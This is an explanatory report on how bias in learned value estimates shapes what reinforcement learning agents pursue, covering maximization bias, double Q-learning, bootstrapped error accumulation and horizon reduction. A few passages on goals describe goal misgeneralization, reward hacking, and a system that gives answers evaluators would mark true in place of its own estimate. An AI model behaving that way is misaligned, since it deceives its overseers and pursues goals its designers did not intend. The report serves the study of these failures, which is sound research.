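# How Bias in Learned Value Estimates Shapes What Reinforcement Learning Agents Pursue

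## Rewards, learned values and what counts as an agent's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Reward* is a number that the environment or its designer gives the agent at each step. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build strong backgammon and Go players, dispatch taxis and price hotel rooms, and AI companies now use it late in training large language models.

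Reward often comes late. A chess program may make the mistake that loses the game forty moves before the game ends, so it needs a way to judge positions during play. Many agents use a *value function*, a learned estimate of the reward still to come, and this estimate guides their choices more directly than the reward does. Even if the designer specifies exactly the right reward, the agent may learn estimates that are consistently too high for some situations and too low for others. This raises the question of what the agent is then pursuing.

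### Reward, return and value in a two-state problem

Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) includes a complete reinforcement learning problem small enough to solve by hand. It simplifies a model of bus engines that the economist John Rust published in 1987. A maintenance manager inspects an engine once each period. The *state* is whatever about the situation affects what happens next, which here is the engine's mileage, low or high. The manager has two *actions*, keeping the engine or replacing it. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability.

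The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a *discount factor* γ once for every period of delay. If the manager keeps the engine for two periods, finds the mileage high, replaces the engine, and then keeps the new one, the rewards are 1, 1, −0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return over those four periods is 1 + 0.9 − 0.405 + 0.729, or about 2.22.

| Mileage | Action | Reward | Next mileage | Expected return if all later choices are the best ones |
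|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.0 | Low or high, at even odds | 5.34 |
| Low | Replace | −0.5 | Low | 4.31 |
| High | Keep | 0.2 | High | 4.08 |
| High | Replace | −0.5 | Low | 4.31 |

The last column gives the value function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a policy, in this case the best one. The other kind of value function, V(s), is the expected return from state s when the policy also chooses the first action. Under the best policy, V is 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high mileage. Replacing a worn engine has a lower immediate reward than keeping it (−0.5 against 0.2) but a higher value, because it leads back to the low-mileage state, where the rewards are better.

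Values at neighboring moments have to fit together, since the return from now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts this in symbols:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E takes the average over everything that might happen. For the best policy the corresponding equation is

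Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The table passes the check: keeping a worn engine gives 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, which is 4.08.

At high mileage, the values of "keep" and "replace" differ by only 0.23. Suppose a learned table puts "keep" at 4.40 instead of 4.08 and is right everywhere else. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never replace a worn engine. If nothing corrects the table, the agent collects 0.2 a period indefinitely, for a return of 2.0 instead of the 4.31 it could have earned. The reward hasn't changed, but someone who saw only the agent's choices could reasonably conclude that replacement costs far more than it does.

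### Learning values from experience

An agent rarely has access to the probabilities in such a table, so it must estimate values from the rewards and states it observes. It does this by adjusting each estimate slightly toward a *target*, which differs between methods.

Monte Carlo methods use observed returns only. The agent plays an episode to its end, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way toward that total G:

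V(s) ← V(s) + α [ G − V(s) ]

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, does without the wait. After a single step it builds a target from the one reward it has seen and its own current estimate of the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, applies the same idea to actions. Its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the highest estimated value of any next action, discounted by γ. Training an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*.

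The faulty engine table shows the difference. Suppose the agent keeps a low-mileage engine, receives 1, and finds that the mileage is now high. The Q-learning target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.40 = 4.96, slightly above the 4.88 that the correct table would give, so the error about worn engines carries over into the estimate for low-mileage ones. A Monte Carlo target would include only the rewards the agent went on to receive, which come to 2.8 over a long run if it never replaces the engine.

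Bootstrapping reduces the variance of value estimates but can bias them. *Variance* measures how widely estimates scatter from one sample to another, and *bias* is the gap between their average and the true value. Averaging reduces variance, so the mean of a hundred independent returns has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single return. It doesn't reduce bias, so an estimator that is 0.3 too high on average will still be 0.3 too high after a million samples, unless the cause of the bias goes away. As Rawat explains, a Monte Carlo return is unbiased but noisy because it adds up every random reward until the end of the episode. A one-step TD target depends on one random reward and one random transition, so it varies much less, but it includes any error in the current estimate. Many algorithms use a parameter λ to set a target between the two, where 0 gives the one-step target and 1 gives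 the Monte Carlo return.

The bias in a TD target can shrink as the estimates improve. Q-learning converges to the correct values if it keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair, visits every pair infinitely often and decreases its step sizes suitably. There is no such general guarantee with neural networks, which share parameters across states. The maximum in the Q-learning target is another source of bias, since the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. In this report, *value bias* means a systematic gap between estimated and true value, called *overestimation* when it is positive and *underestimation* when it is negative.

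Choosing the action with the highest Q is practical when there are only a few actions to compare. A robot arm that can apply any torque in a continuous range would have to solve an optimization problem at every step to find that action. *Actor-critic* methods avoid this by training two models, a *critic* that estimates values and an *actor* that serves as the policy. The actor is trained using the critic's estimates. In the simplest version, a positive TD error after an action means the outcome was better than the critic predicted, so the update makes that action more likely. The actor can run without the critic once training ends, so the critic's errors affect behavior through their influence on the actor's training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update, became the default actor-critic method for large-scale work.

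The source of the agent's data also matters. An *online* agent gathers new data by acting, nearly always in a simulator. An *offline* agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as a log of past decisions, and cannot try an action to check whether a high estimate of its value is correct. Methods also differ in which policy they evaluate. *On-policy* methods estimate the value of the policy that collects the data, while *off-policy* methods learn about one policy from data that another produced.

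That second distinction can change what an agent avoids even when no estimate is wrong. In a standard exercise, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge and occasionally takes a random step to explore. Q-learning, which is off-policy, learns the values of the best route and walks right beside the cliff. Sarsa, a related on-policy method, uses the next action the agent actually takes in its target. Its values therefore include the occasional random step over the edge, and it learns to keep its distance. Both sets of values are correct, but for different policies, so a claim that value estimates are biased has to specify which policy's true values they are compared with.

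### Goals as patterns of choice

This report uses *effective goal* to mean the objective that best predicts an agent's choices, including in situations unlike its training. The definition makes no claim about inner experience or intent. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps predict what the system does.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. To test the hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese, they take the most random policy for each rate of reaching it, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum, and choose the rate that best predicts the mouse's behavior. The score is how much better this policy predicts the behavior than a coin flip does, measured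 in log-probability. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores the maximum, 0.69. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs *from* the cheese also scores 0.69, so the score measures how strongly an objective organizes behavior, but not whether the agent seeks or avoids the thing.

An agent's choices during training are weak evidence of its goal, because many objectives can predict them equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to answer questions about the weather. Training could produce a system that reports its own best estimate, or one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. As long as the evaluators make no mistakes, the two can give identical answers. Friedl and colleagues proved that no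 training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee the honest system, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The difference appears only when circumstances change, which is why the definition of an effective goal gives such weight to unfamiliar situations.

An agent can be said to have a goal only if it doesn't simply flounder in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with PPO agents in small mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given color and shape, some of them on one object and then on another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pairing. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, with the difference between two scores setting the odds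 of choosing one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs, although nothing in the training required the agents to be that consistent. Agents trained on two objects in turn also kept some preference for the features of the first after training on the second.

This result comes from toy mazes and concerns only choices between objects. Scoring those choices cannot reveal a preference for corners, for example. The problem is general in research on goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioral measures depend on what their formalism already assumes about goals and agents. An effective goal is always the best predictor among the candidates researchers compared. This is a real limitation, but a tolerable one when the candidates are definite, as when researchers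 test whether the true reward or some distorted version of it better predicts what an agent does.

Several other failures can produce behavior that looks like value bias. *Reward misspecification* occurs when the reward, as written or learned, does not rank outcomes the way the designer would. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it similarly. *Reward misgeneralization* occurs when a learned reward model is right on its training data but wrong on new cases. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal.

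The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the first of these "goal misspecification". A learned reward can also be misspecified because it generalizes badly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows this with a model that splits a learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to accompany it in the human preference data. If the feature no longer accompanies acceptability in deployment, training on that reward can lower the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. The standard reference for goal misgeneralization is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), which gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent that had learned to reach a coin ran past it when the coin was no longer in its usual place.

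Writers on AI safety often divide the alignment problem in two. *The technical alignment problem*, a post in a series on brain-like artificial general intelligence, defines the two parts for reinforcement learning as "outer alignment", whether the reward function matches the designer's intentions, and "inner alignment", whether the value function agrees with the reward. Value bias is a failure of inner alignment, but it can appear even in situations the agent trained on. The agent that never replaces a worn engine, for example, faces the same two mileages and the same rewards as in training.

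## Why choosing the highest estimate inflates values

The maximum in the Q-learning target biases learned values upward, even when the estimate for each action is right on average.

### The bias of a maximum

Suppose two actions are both worth 4, and an agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Each estimate is correct on average. The higher estimate is 5 in three of the four equally likely combinations, and 3 only when both estimates are low, so it averages 4.5.

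The general argument is short. Let Q̂(a) be the estimated value of action a. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular action, and averaging preserves that order. The average of the maximum is therefore at least as high as the average estimate for any action, including the best one:

E[ max Q̂(a) ] ≥ max E[ Q̂(a) ]

The expected maximum of a set of estimates is at least as high as the maximum of their expected values. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function. The maximum is convex because the maximum of a weighted average of two sets of estimates is never higher than the same weighted average of their maxima. If the estimates are unbiased, the maximum of their expected values is the true value of the best action, and the amount by which the expected maximum exceeds it is the *maximization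 bias*. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) notes that researchers have studied the same bias in economics, decision analysis and auctions. Auction theorists call it the winner's curse, because the bidder who values an oil field most highly wins it and is probably the one who overestimated it most.

The size of the bias depends on how noisy the estimates are and how many there are. For n equally good actions with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the bias is σ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, or about 0.56σ for two actions and 1.54σ for ten. It grows slowly with n and never exceeds σ√(2 ln n). *QSIM* (2026) applies this bound to teams of agents, where each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, so the bound rises from 2.1σ for one agent to 4.8σ for the team.

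The bias shrinks when one action is clearly best, because errors then rarely change which estimate comes out on top. Rawat simulated both cases:

| Actions | Standard deviation of errors | Bias if all actions are equally good | Bias if one action is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | less than 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.36 | less than 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.52 | less than 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
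| 8 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 1 | 2.07 | 1.16 |

The inflation depends on how large the noise is relative to the gap between the actions' values. In the bus-engine problem, the values of keeping and replacing a worn engine differ by only 0.23. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise the maximum by 0.003 on average, but errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 raise it by 0.18, nearly four fifths of the gap.

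Taking the maximum inflates the value of reaching a state without changing which action ranks first there, so the damage appears one step earlier, when the agent chooses whether to go to that state. The agent therefore tends to overrate states that offer many similar actions with uncertain results. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) reran an example of this from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook. The agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, to a state where every action ends the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1, so going left is always the worse choice. The agent picks a random direction 10% of the time to explore, so an otherwise perfect agent would go left in 5% of episodes. After 500 episodes, Q-learning still went left nearly twice that often, because some action on the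 left had usually received lucky rewards and the maximum picked it out.

### How much error Q-learning can tolerate

Researchers first traced this problem in Q-learning when they tried to combine the algorithm with neural networks and other function approximators, which estimate values for unfamiliar states by generalizing from familiar ones. Learning often failed even when the approximator could represent good values. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified overestimation as a main cause.

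They modeled the approximator's errors as independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the highest estimate is then too high by an average of

c = ε (n − 1) / (n + 1)

The formula holds because, on average, n random points divide an interval of length 2ε into n + 1 equal parts, so the highest point lies 2ε/(n + 1) below the top. The Q-learning target multiplies the maximum by the discount factor γ, so it is too high by γc. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to γc in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and close to zero in board games, where few moves are.

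They then asked how much bias an agent could tolerate in a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. For the agent to head toward the goal, values must rise as it gets closer. The last action is worth 1, and the one before it should be worth γ. With the bias, the estimate for that earlier action becomes γ(1 + c), which exceeds 1 if γ is greater than 1/(1 + c). The agent would then value being a step away from the goal more than reaching it. With five actions and ε = 0.3, c is 0.2, so this happens at any discount factor above 0.83.

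Lowering the discount factor creates a different problem on long paths. Suppose an agent on a path of L steps has learned every value correctly except the first. The first action is truly worth γ^L and the second γ^(L−1), and the difference between them must be at least γc, or the bias will reverse their order. The difference is small both when γ is close to 1, because the two values are nearly equal, and when γ is low, because both are nearly zero. With five actions and ε = 0.1, no discount factor works for paths longer than seven steps. A 60-step path requires ε to be below 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward at the goal.

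These are worst cases, since they assume the largest possible bias. Thrun and Schwartz also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle to a goal, using six kinds of approximator. Even with the most successful one, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With one of the weaker ones, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. The experiment supports the prediction that high discount factors are dangerous, but the exact limits assume that errors are independent, which is generally untrue of neural networks. Thrun and Schwartz proposed several remedies, including biasing estimates downward where data are sparse, an idea later used in offline methods.

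### Picking with one estimate and scoring with another

Random rewards can produce the same bias even in a table of values, which has no approximation error. Hado van Hasselt demonstrated this with roulette in *Double Q-learning* (2010). His agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for $0, which is the best choice. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A better learning rate schedule reduced this to about $9.60. Q-learning was still guaranteed to converge eventually, but an agent acting on these values would have kept gambling for a very long time.

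The cause is that Q-learning uses the same numbers to pick the next action and to score it. An action that comes out on top is likely to have a positive error, and the score includes that error. Van Hasselt's solution, *double Q-learning*, keeps two tables of values, A and B, and works as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, using the values in both tables to choose it, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
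2. It picks one of the tables at random to update, say A.
3. It finds the action a* that has the highest value in state s′ according to table A.
4. It looks up the value of a* in table B, and moves A's estimate for (s, a) toward r + γ Q_B(s′, a*).

Because the two tables learn from different experiences, an error that led A to pick a* is mostly unrelated to B's error for the same action. B's score for a* is therefore right on average. When the agent updates table B, the tables swap roles.

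However, A may have picked the wrong action. B then gives a fair score to an inferior choice, and the result is too low as an estimate of the best action's value. Peer, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning*, write the bias as a sum over actions:

bias = Σ P(A picks a) × [ μ(a) − μ(best) ]

Here μ(a) is the true value of action a. No term can be positive. The bias is zero if A always picks the best action or if all actions are equally good, which is when ordinary Q-learning does worst. The worn engine falls between these extremes. If each table's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, A will pick the worse action about 37% of the time, and that action's true value is 0.23 lower. The double estimate is then about 0.09 too low on average, compared with 0.18 too high for the single maximum.

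The underestimation can be large after passing through several states. Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and double Q-learning on a three-by-three grid where each step gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, and the goal gives 5. The true value of the starting state is 0.36. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) repeated the test and found that Q-learning's estimate was about 14 too high and double Q-learning's was more than 7 too low. Even so, van Hasselt found that double Q-learning received much better rewards, so its values, though inaccurate, ranked the moves better than Q-learning's did.

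Low estimates can also distort behavior. Wagenbach and Sabatelli found that double Q-learning played blackjack too defensively, tending to stand when it should have drawn another card. Peer and colleagues tested a version of the left-or-right example in which the uncertain branch had an average reward of either −0.2 or +0.2. Q-learning did poorly when the average was negative because it entered the branch too often. Double Q-learning did poorly when the average was positive, which they attribute to pessimism. But their formula predicts no bias among equally good actions, so the pessimism presumably arose during learning, for example from the way the agent sampled actions.

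Given these results, neither bias seems safe in general. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* proposes an estimate between the high and low ones, with a parameter that can cancel the bias if set correctly. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's grid world, its estimate was still more than 6 too low, while a small constant learning rate gave an error of about 0.1 without a second table. Other methods deliberately favor underestimation by taking the lowest of several critics' estimates.

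### Inflated values in Atari games

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that the bias can persist even in a deterministic environment, without the random payouts of roulette. Suppose a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero but have a mean square of C. Unless all the errors are zero, at least one must be positive, so the highest estimate is too high. The overestimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)). The errors can come from any source and need not be independent.

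A more flexible approximator doesn't necessarily reduce overestimation. In one illustration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the values of each of ten equally good actions, using exact values from a slightly different set of states for each curve. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state. When they used curves flexible enough to pass through every sampled value, the overestimation between the sampled states got worse. Overestimation between samples is a particular danger for offline agents.

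Their main experiments used DQN, a system that learns to play Atari video games by Q-learning, with a neural network that reads the screen and outputs a value for each action. DQN already computed its targets with a second network, the *target network*, which was a copy of the main one refreshed every 10,000 steps. *Double DQN* picks the next action with the main network and scores it with the target network. This only partly separates picking from scoring, since the target network is an older copy of the main one, but it left the rest of DQN unchanged, which allowed a clean comparison between the two systems.

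Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN on 49 games for 200 million frames each, using the settings other researchers had chosen for DQN. To measure bias, they compared the average value estimate during training with the discounted return the trained agent earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores dropped as its estimates grew enormously. Double DQN learned much more stably in both games, which suggests that overestimation caused the drop in scores.

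On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, Double DQN raised the median score from DQN's 93% to 115%. The improvement was larger when the agents started from positions in a human expert's games, so that they couldn't rely on a memorized sequence of moves. In that test, the median rose from 47% to 88%, and to 117% after some tuning. In the first test, the Road Runner score rose from 233% to 617%, but Double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 of the 49 games, and the Centipede score fell from 63% to 21%.

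Overestimation was universal, but reducing it didn't always help. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that inflated values are not harmful in themselves. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the agent ranks actions the same way and behaves the same. DQN played Pong optimally despite overestimating its returns. Wagenbach and Sabatelli found a more extreme case in a pole-balancing task. DQN overestimated a true value of about 181 by more than 1,400 and still performed as well as Double DQN, which underestimated it by 132.

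Inflation does harm when it is uneven, because it can then make a worse state look better than a good one. Bootstrapping passes these false comparisons back to earlier states. The roulette agent's errors were almost identical across all the bets, so they hardly affected which bet it preferred. But they did not apply to walking away, so the agent got its most important choice wrong, which was whether to bet at all. The average overestimate is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will seek. The Atari experiments measured averages, so their evidence for uneven inflation is indirect and comes from the improvement in scores.

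Maximization bias also differs from the deliberate optimism that designers sometimes use to encourage exploration. In that technique, the agent assigns high values to actions it has rarely tried and lowers them as it learns more. Maximization bias comes from the updates themselves and can persist long after an action has become familiar. The roulette agent's estimates were still too high after it had updated the estimate for every bet 100,000 times.

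### A feedback loop through shared features

Maximization bias depends on errors that happen to favor one action over another. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second source of inflation, which starts from a genuine reward and arises from the usual design of networks like DQN's. Most of the network converts the screen into a set of features that all actions share. A separate output for each action then converts those features into a value. If two screens look alike, the network gives similar values to the same action in both.

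Suppose an agent playing the maze game Alien moves up and immediately receives a reward. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Training raises the value of "up" in the state before the reward.
2. The next state looks nearly the same, so the value of "up" rises there too. The other actions have their own outputs, and their values rise much less.
3. "Up" now tends to have the highest value in the next state, so the maximum in the Q-learning target selects it.
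4. The target for the first state is the reward plus this newly raised value, discounted. The value of "up" in the first state rises again, and the process repeats.

Chen and colleagues calculated how far this could go. If the values of "up" in the two states rise together, each round replaces the estimate Q with r + γQ. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate that starts at 0 goes to 1, then 1.99, then 2.97, and eventually approaches

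r / (1 − γ) = 100

This is the return from receiving the reward at every step forever, although the agent received it only once. The calculation assumes that training keeps replaying a single transition, that the maximum always selects the same action, and that the two values stay equal. In ordinary training, the agent also learns from what happened after the reward, which pulls the next state's value back down. Inflation could grow as large as this limit, but it should usually be much smaller.

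This inflation is uneven from the start, because it applies to one action in states that resemble a rewarded state. Double Q-learning would probably do little to prevent it. Two networks with the same design that both learn from the rewarded transition would both raise the value of "up", so when the first network selects "up", the second would also give it an inflated value.

To look for the loop, Chen and colleagues trained an agent on Alien, which has 18 actions. In each training batch of 32 transitions, they counted how often the highest-valued action in the next state was the same as the action the agent had just taken. If the two were unrelated and all actions were equally likely, about 1.8 transitions per batch would match. The counts stayed high throughout training. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because an agent in a corridor often should keep going in the same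 direction, so correct values would produce matches too. The counts also included all transitions, although the loop requires a positive reward.

To fix this, they exclude the action just taken from the maximum whenever the reward was positive. This breaks the loop, but it makes the target too low when repeating the action is best. They combined the rule with several other changes, including a group of networks and resets for layers whose weights had become unbalanced. On 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience each, the full system reached a median of 105% of human performance, compared with 92% for the best earlier method in their comparison. The earlier method had the higher mean, 225% against 180%. Because the system combines so many changes, these scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from breaking the loop.

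## How bootstrapping carries an error from state to state

Bootstrapping can spread an error to states whose own data are accurate. In the bus-engine problem, the faulty entry for keeping a worn engine raises the highest estimate at high mileage from 4.31 to 4.40. If nothing corrects that entry, Q-learning settles on 5.42 instead of 5.34 for keeping a low-mileage engine, so most of the error carries over to the low-mileage state.

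Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* that an estimate inherits overestimation or underestimation from the estimate that follows it. The discount factor shrinks the inherited error slightly at each step. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 at one state becomes 0.99 at the state before it and about 0.37 a hundred steps back. But errors grow when each update adds a new error to the one it inherits.

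### A small bias at every update

Suppose every update aims too high by a small amount b. The cause might be the maximum over noisy estimates, or a network that cannot fit the values exactly. Let e be the error in a state's estimate once learning has settled, and e′ the error at the next state. The target contains the new bias plus the discounted error from the next state, so

e = b + γ e′

One step before the end of an episode, the error is b. Two steps before the end it is b + γb, and n steps before the end it is

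e = b (1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) = b (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

As n grows, the error approaches b/(1 − γ). With b = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the error is about 3.2 at 100 steps from the end, and its limit is 5, a hundred times the bias of a single update.

The limit depends heavily on the discount factor γ. The same bias of 0.05 accumulates to 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and to 50 at γ = 0.999. The reinforcement learning researcher Seohong Park suggests in a 2025 post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, that this is the main reason practitioners almost never set γ above 0.999.

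Whether such an error matters depends on the task. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, the true value of each state at γ = 0.99 is 100, so an error of 5 is only 5% of it. Raising γ increases true values and accumulated errors by the same factor, so the relative error stays the same. But if the only reward is 1 at the goal, no true value can exceed 1, and an error of 5 is at least five times the true value.

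A bias b that is the same at every update still produces different errors at different states, because states farther from the end accumulate more of it. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a route of 10 steps or a route of 50. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.91 and the long one 0.61. If b is 0.05, the learned values are 1.39 and 2.59, and the agent takes the long route, as though each step gave a small reward. If b is −0.05, the learned values are 0.44 and −1.36. The agent then ranks the routes correctly, but if its only choices were the long route and stopping immediately for a reward of 0, it would stop.

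### Two routes with different amounts of choice

The bias can also vary between states, since the maximum inflates values more where there are many actions of similar value. Suppose an agent starts at a fork. One route leads to a state with a single action that gives a reward of 1.0, and the other leads to a state with ten actions that give 0.8 each. Every reward estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and γ is 0.9.

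| | One action paying 1.0 | Ten actions paying 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the route at the fork | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Average of the highest estimate at the end of the route | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Estimated value of the route at the fork | 0.90 | 1.14 |

The expected maximum of ten such errors is 1.54 × 0.3, or 0.46, which raises the estimated value of the second state from 0.8 to 1.26. Discounting reduces this to 1.14 at the fork, well above 0.90, so the agent takes the worse route even though its information about where each route leads is correct.

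These figures are averages over many possible sets of errors. An agent that learns from one fixed set of data has only one set of errors, which may be harmless. If the estimate for the single action is equally noisy, the agent picks the worse route in about 77% of cases.

The example works only if the errors last. With a table of values and an endless supply of new payments, each estimate would converge to its true value and the preference would reverse. Errors often last because data is scarce. If individual payments vary with a standard deviation of 1, a log with eleven records of each action leaves an error of about 0.3. The agent would need about 60 records of each action before the second route's average estimate fell below the first's. More training on the same log cannot remove the errors, because every pass reproduces them.

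Another reason is limited model capacity. A network that fits millions of states with shared parameters will usually be somewhat wrong about many of them, and correcting one estimate can disturb others. More data helps less with these errors. An agent that can act for itself can also correct an overestimate, because it will visit the route it overrates and observe the rewards for the actions there.

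### Testing accumulation with a combination lock

The formula b/(1 − γ) assumes that errors add up in the same direction. Errors in a trained network might instead cancel out. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a task where every true value was known.

The task works like a combination lock. It has H states in a row, and in each state one of two actions is correct. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining.

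Park and colleagues compared two versions of DQN. The first used ordinary one-step targets. The second used an *n-step return*, a target that adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r₍n−1₎ + γ^n max Q(s_n, a)

With n = 64, the value of a state depends directly on the estimate for a state 64 steps later. If each update adds the same bias b, the accumulated error in a long task is b/(1 − γ^n). At γ = 0.99 and b = 0.05, that is 0.11, compared with 5 for the one-step method. Without discounting, the one-step method adds b up to 4,096 times in the longest lock tested, compared with 64 times for the 64-step method.

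Park and colleagues trained both versions on locks with 256 to 4,096 states, using double Q-learning for each. The datasets covered all states and actions evenly, which ruled out a shortage of data. The researchers then measured the TD error and the Q error, which is the gap between an estimate and the true value.

The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger Q errors, which increased with distance from the goal. Its success rate also fell faster as the locks got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target network updates made little difference. The 64-step version did far better with the default network.

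A TD error shows only whether neighboring estimates agree. The error in a state's value is the sum of the TD errors from that state to the goal. If each estimate in a 4,096-state lock misses its target by 0.01, the value at the start can be wrong by 41 steps. Many engineers watch the TD error during training, and they would see nothing unusual in this case.

Small errors can also mislead the agent. At the first state of the longest lock, the correct action is worth about −4,095 and the wrong one about −4,096. If the errors favor the wrong action by more than 1, the agent never leaves the first state.

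Park and colleagues did not report whether the values were too high or too low, so their experiment supports the claim that error accumulates, but not specifically that overestimation does. Since they used double Q-learning, the maximum is unlikely to be the only source of error. The success rates may also overstate the benefit of longer returns. Half of the sequences in the 64-step data consist of 64 wrong actions in a row, so the target for a wrong action includes 64 wasted steps, although one wrong action really wastes only that step and the progress made so far. This makes wrong actions look worse than they are and easier to avoid. It shouldn't explain the smaller Q errors, because it makes the values of wrong actions less accurate.

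### A billion transitions

A lock with thousands of states is an artificial problem, but Park and colleagues used four simulated robotics tasks to test whether enough data and a large enough network could overcome accumulated errors. In one, a robot arm has to rearrange eight cubes. In two others, it has to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out with 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing one button also changes its neighbors. In the fourth, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. The agents learned offline from up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount.

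None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the cubes. Scores often stopped improving well below 100% as the dataset grew. One of the methods, SAC+BC, is an actor-critic method whose actor also learns to stay close to the actions in the data. Networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than before, helped it on some tasks, but it still mastered none of the hardest ones. Training with ten critics instead of two hardly changed the results. The data were probably good enough, because the same methods generally did well on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripted robot.

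What did help was a shorter *horizon*, meaning fewer steps over which the agent has to learn. Park and colleagues first gave SAC+BC n-step returns of 25 steps for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks, and left the network and the rest of the method unchanged. They then built a new method, SHARSA, which also shortens the horizon for the policy. SHARSA works in three stages:

1. A high-level policy, which imitates the data, proposes 32 states that the robot might reach several dozen steps later.
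2. A critic trained on n-step returns picks the one with the highest value.
3. A low-level policy, which also imitates the data, chooses the actions that lead there.

Success rates, in percent, were as follows. The maze results are for 100 million transitions and the others for a billion.

| Task | SAC+BC with one-step targets | SAC+BC with n-step returns | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 16 | 71 | 96 |
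| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 16 | 36 | 71 |
| Humanoid maze | 36 | 91 | 53 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 21 |

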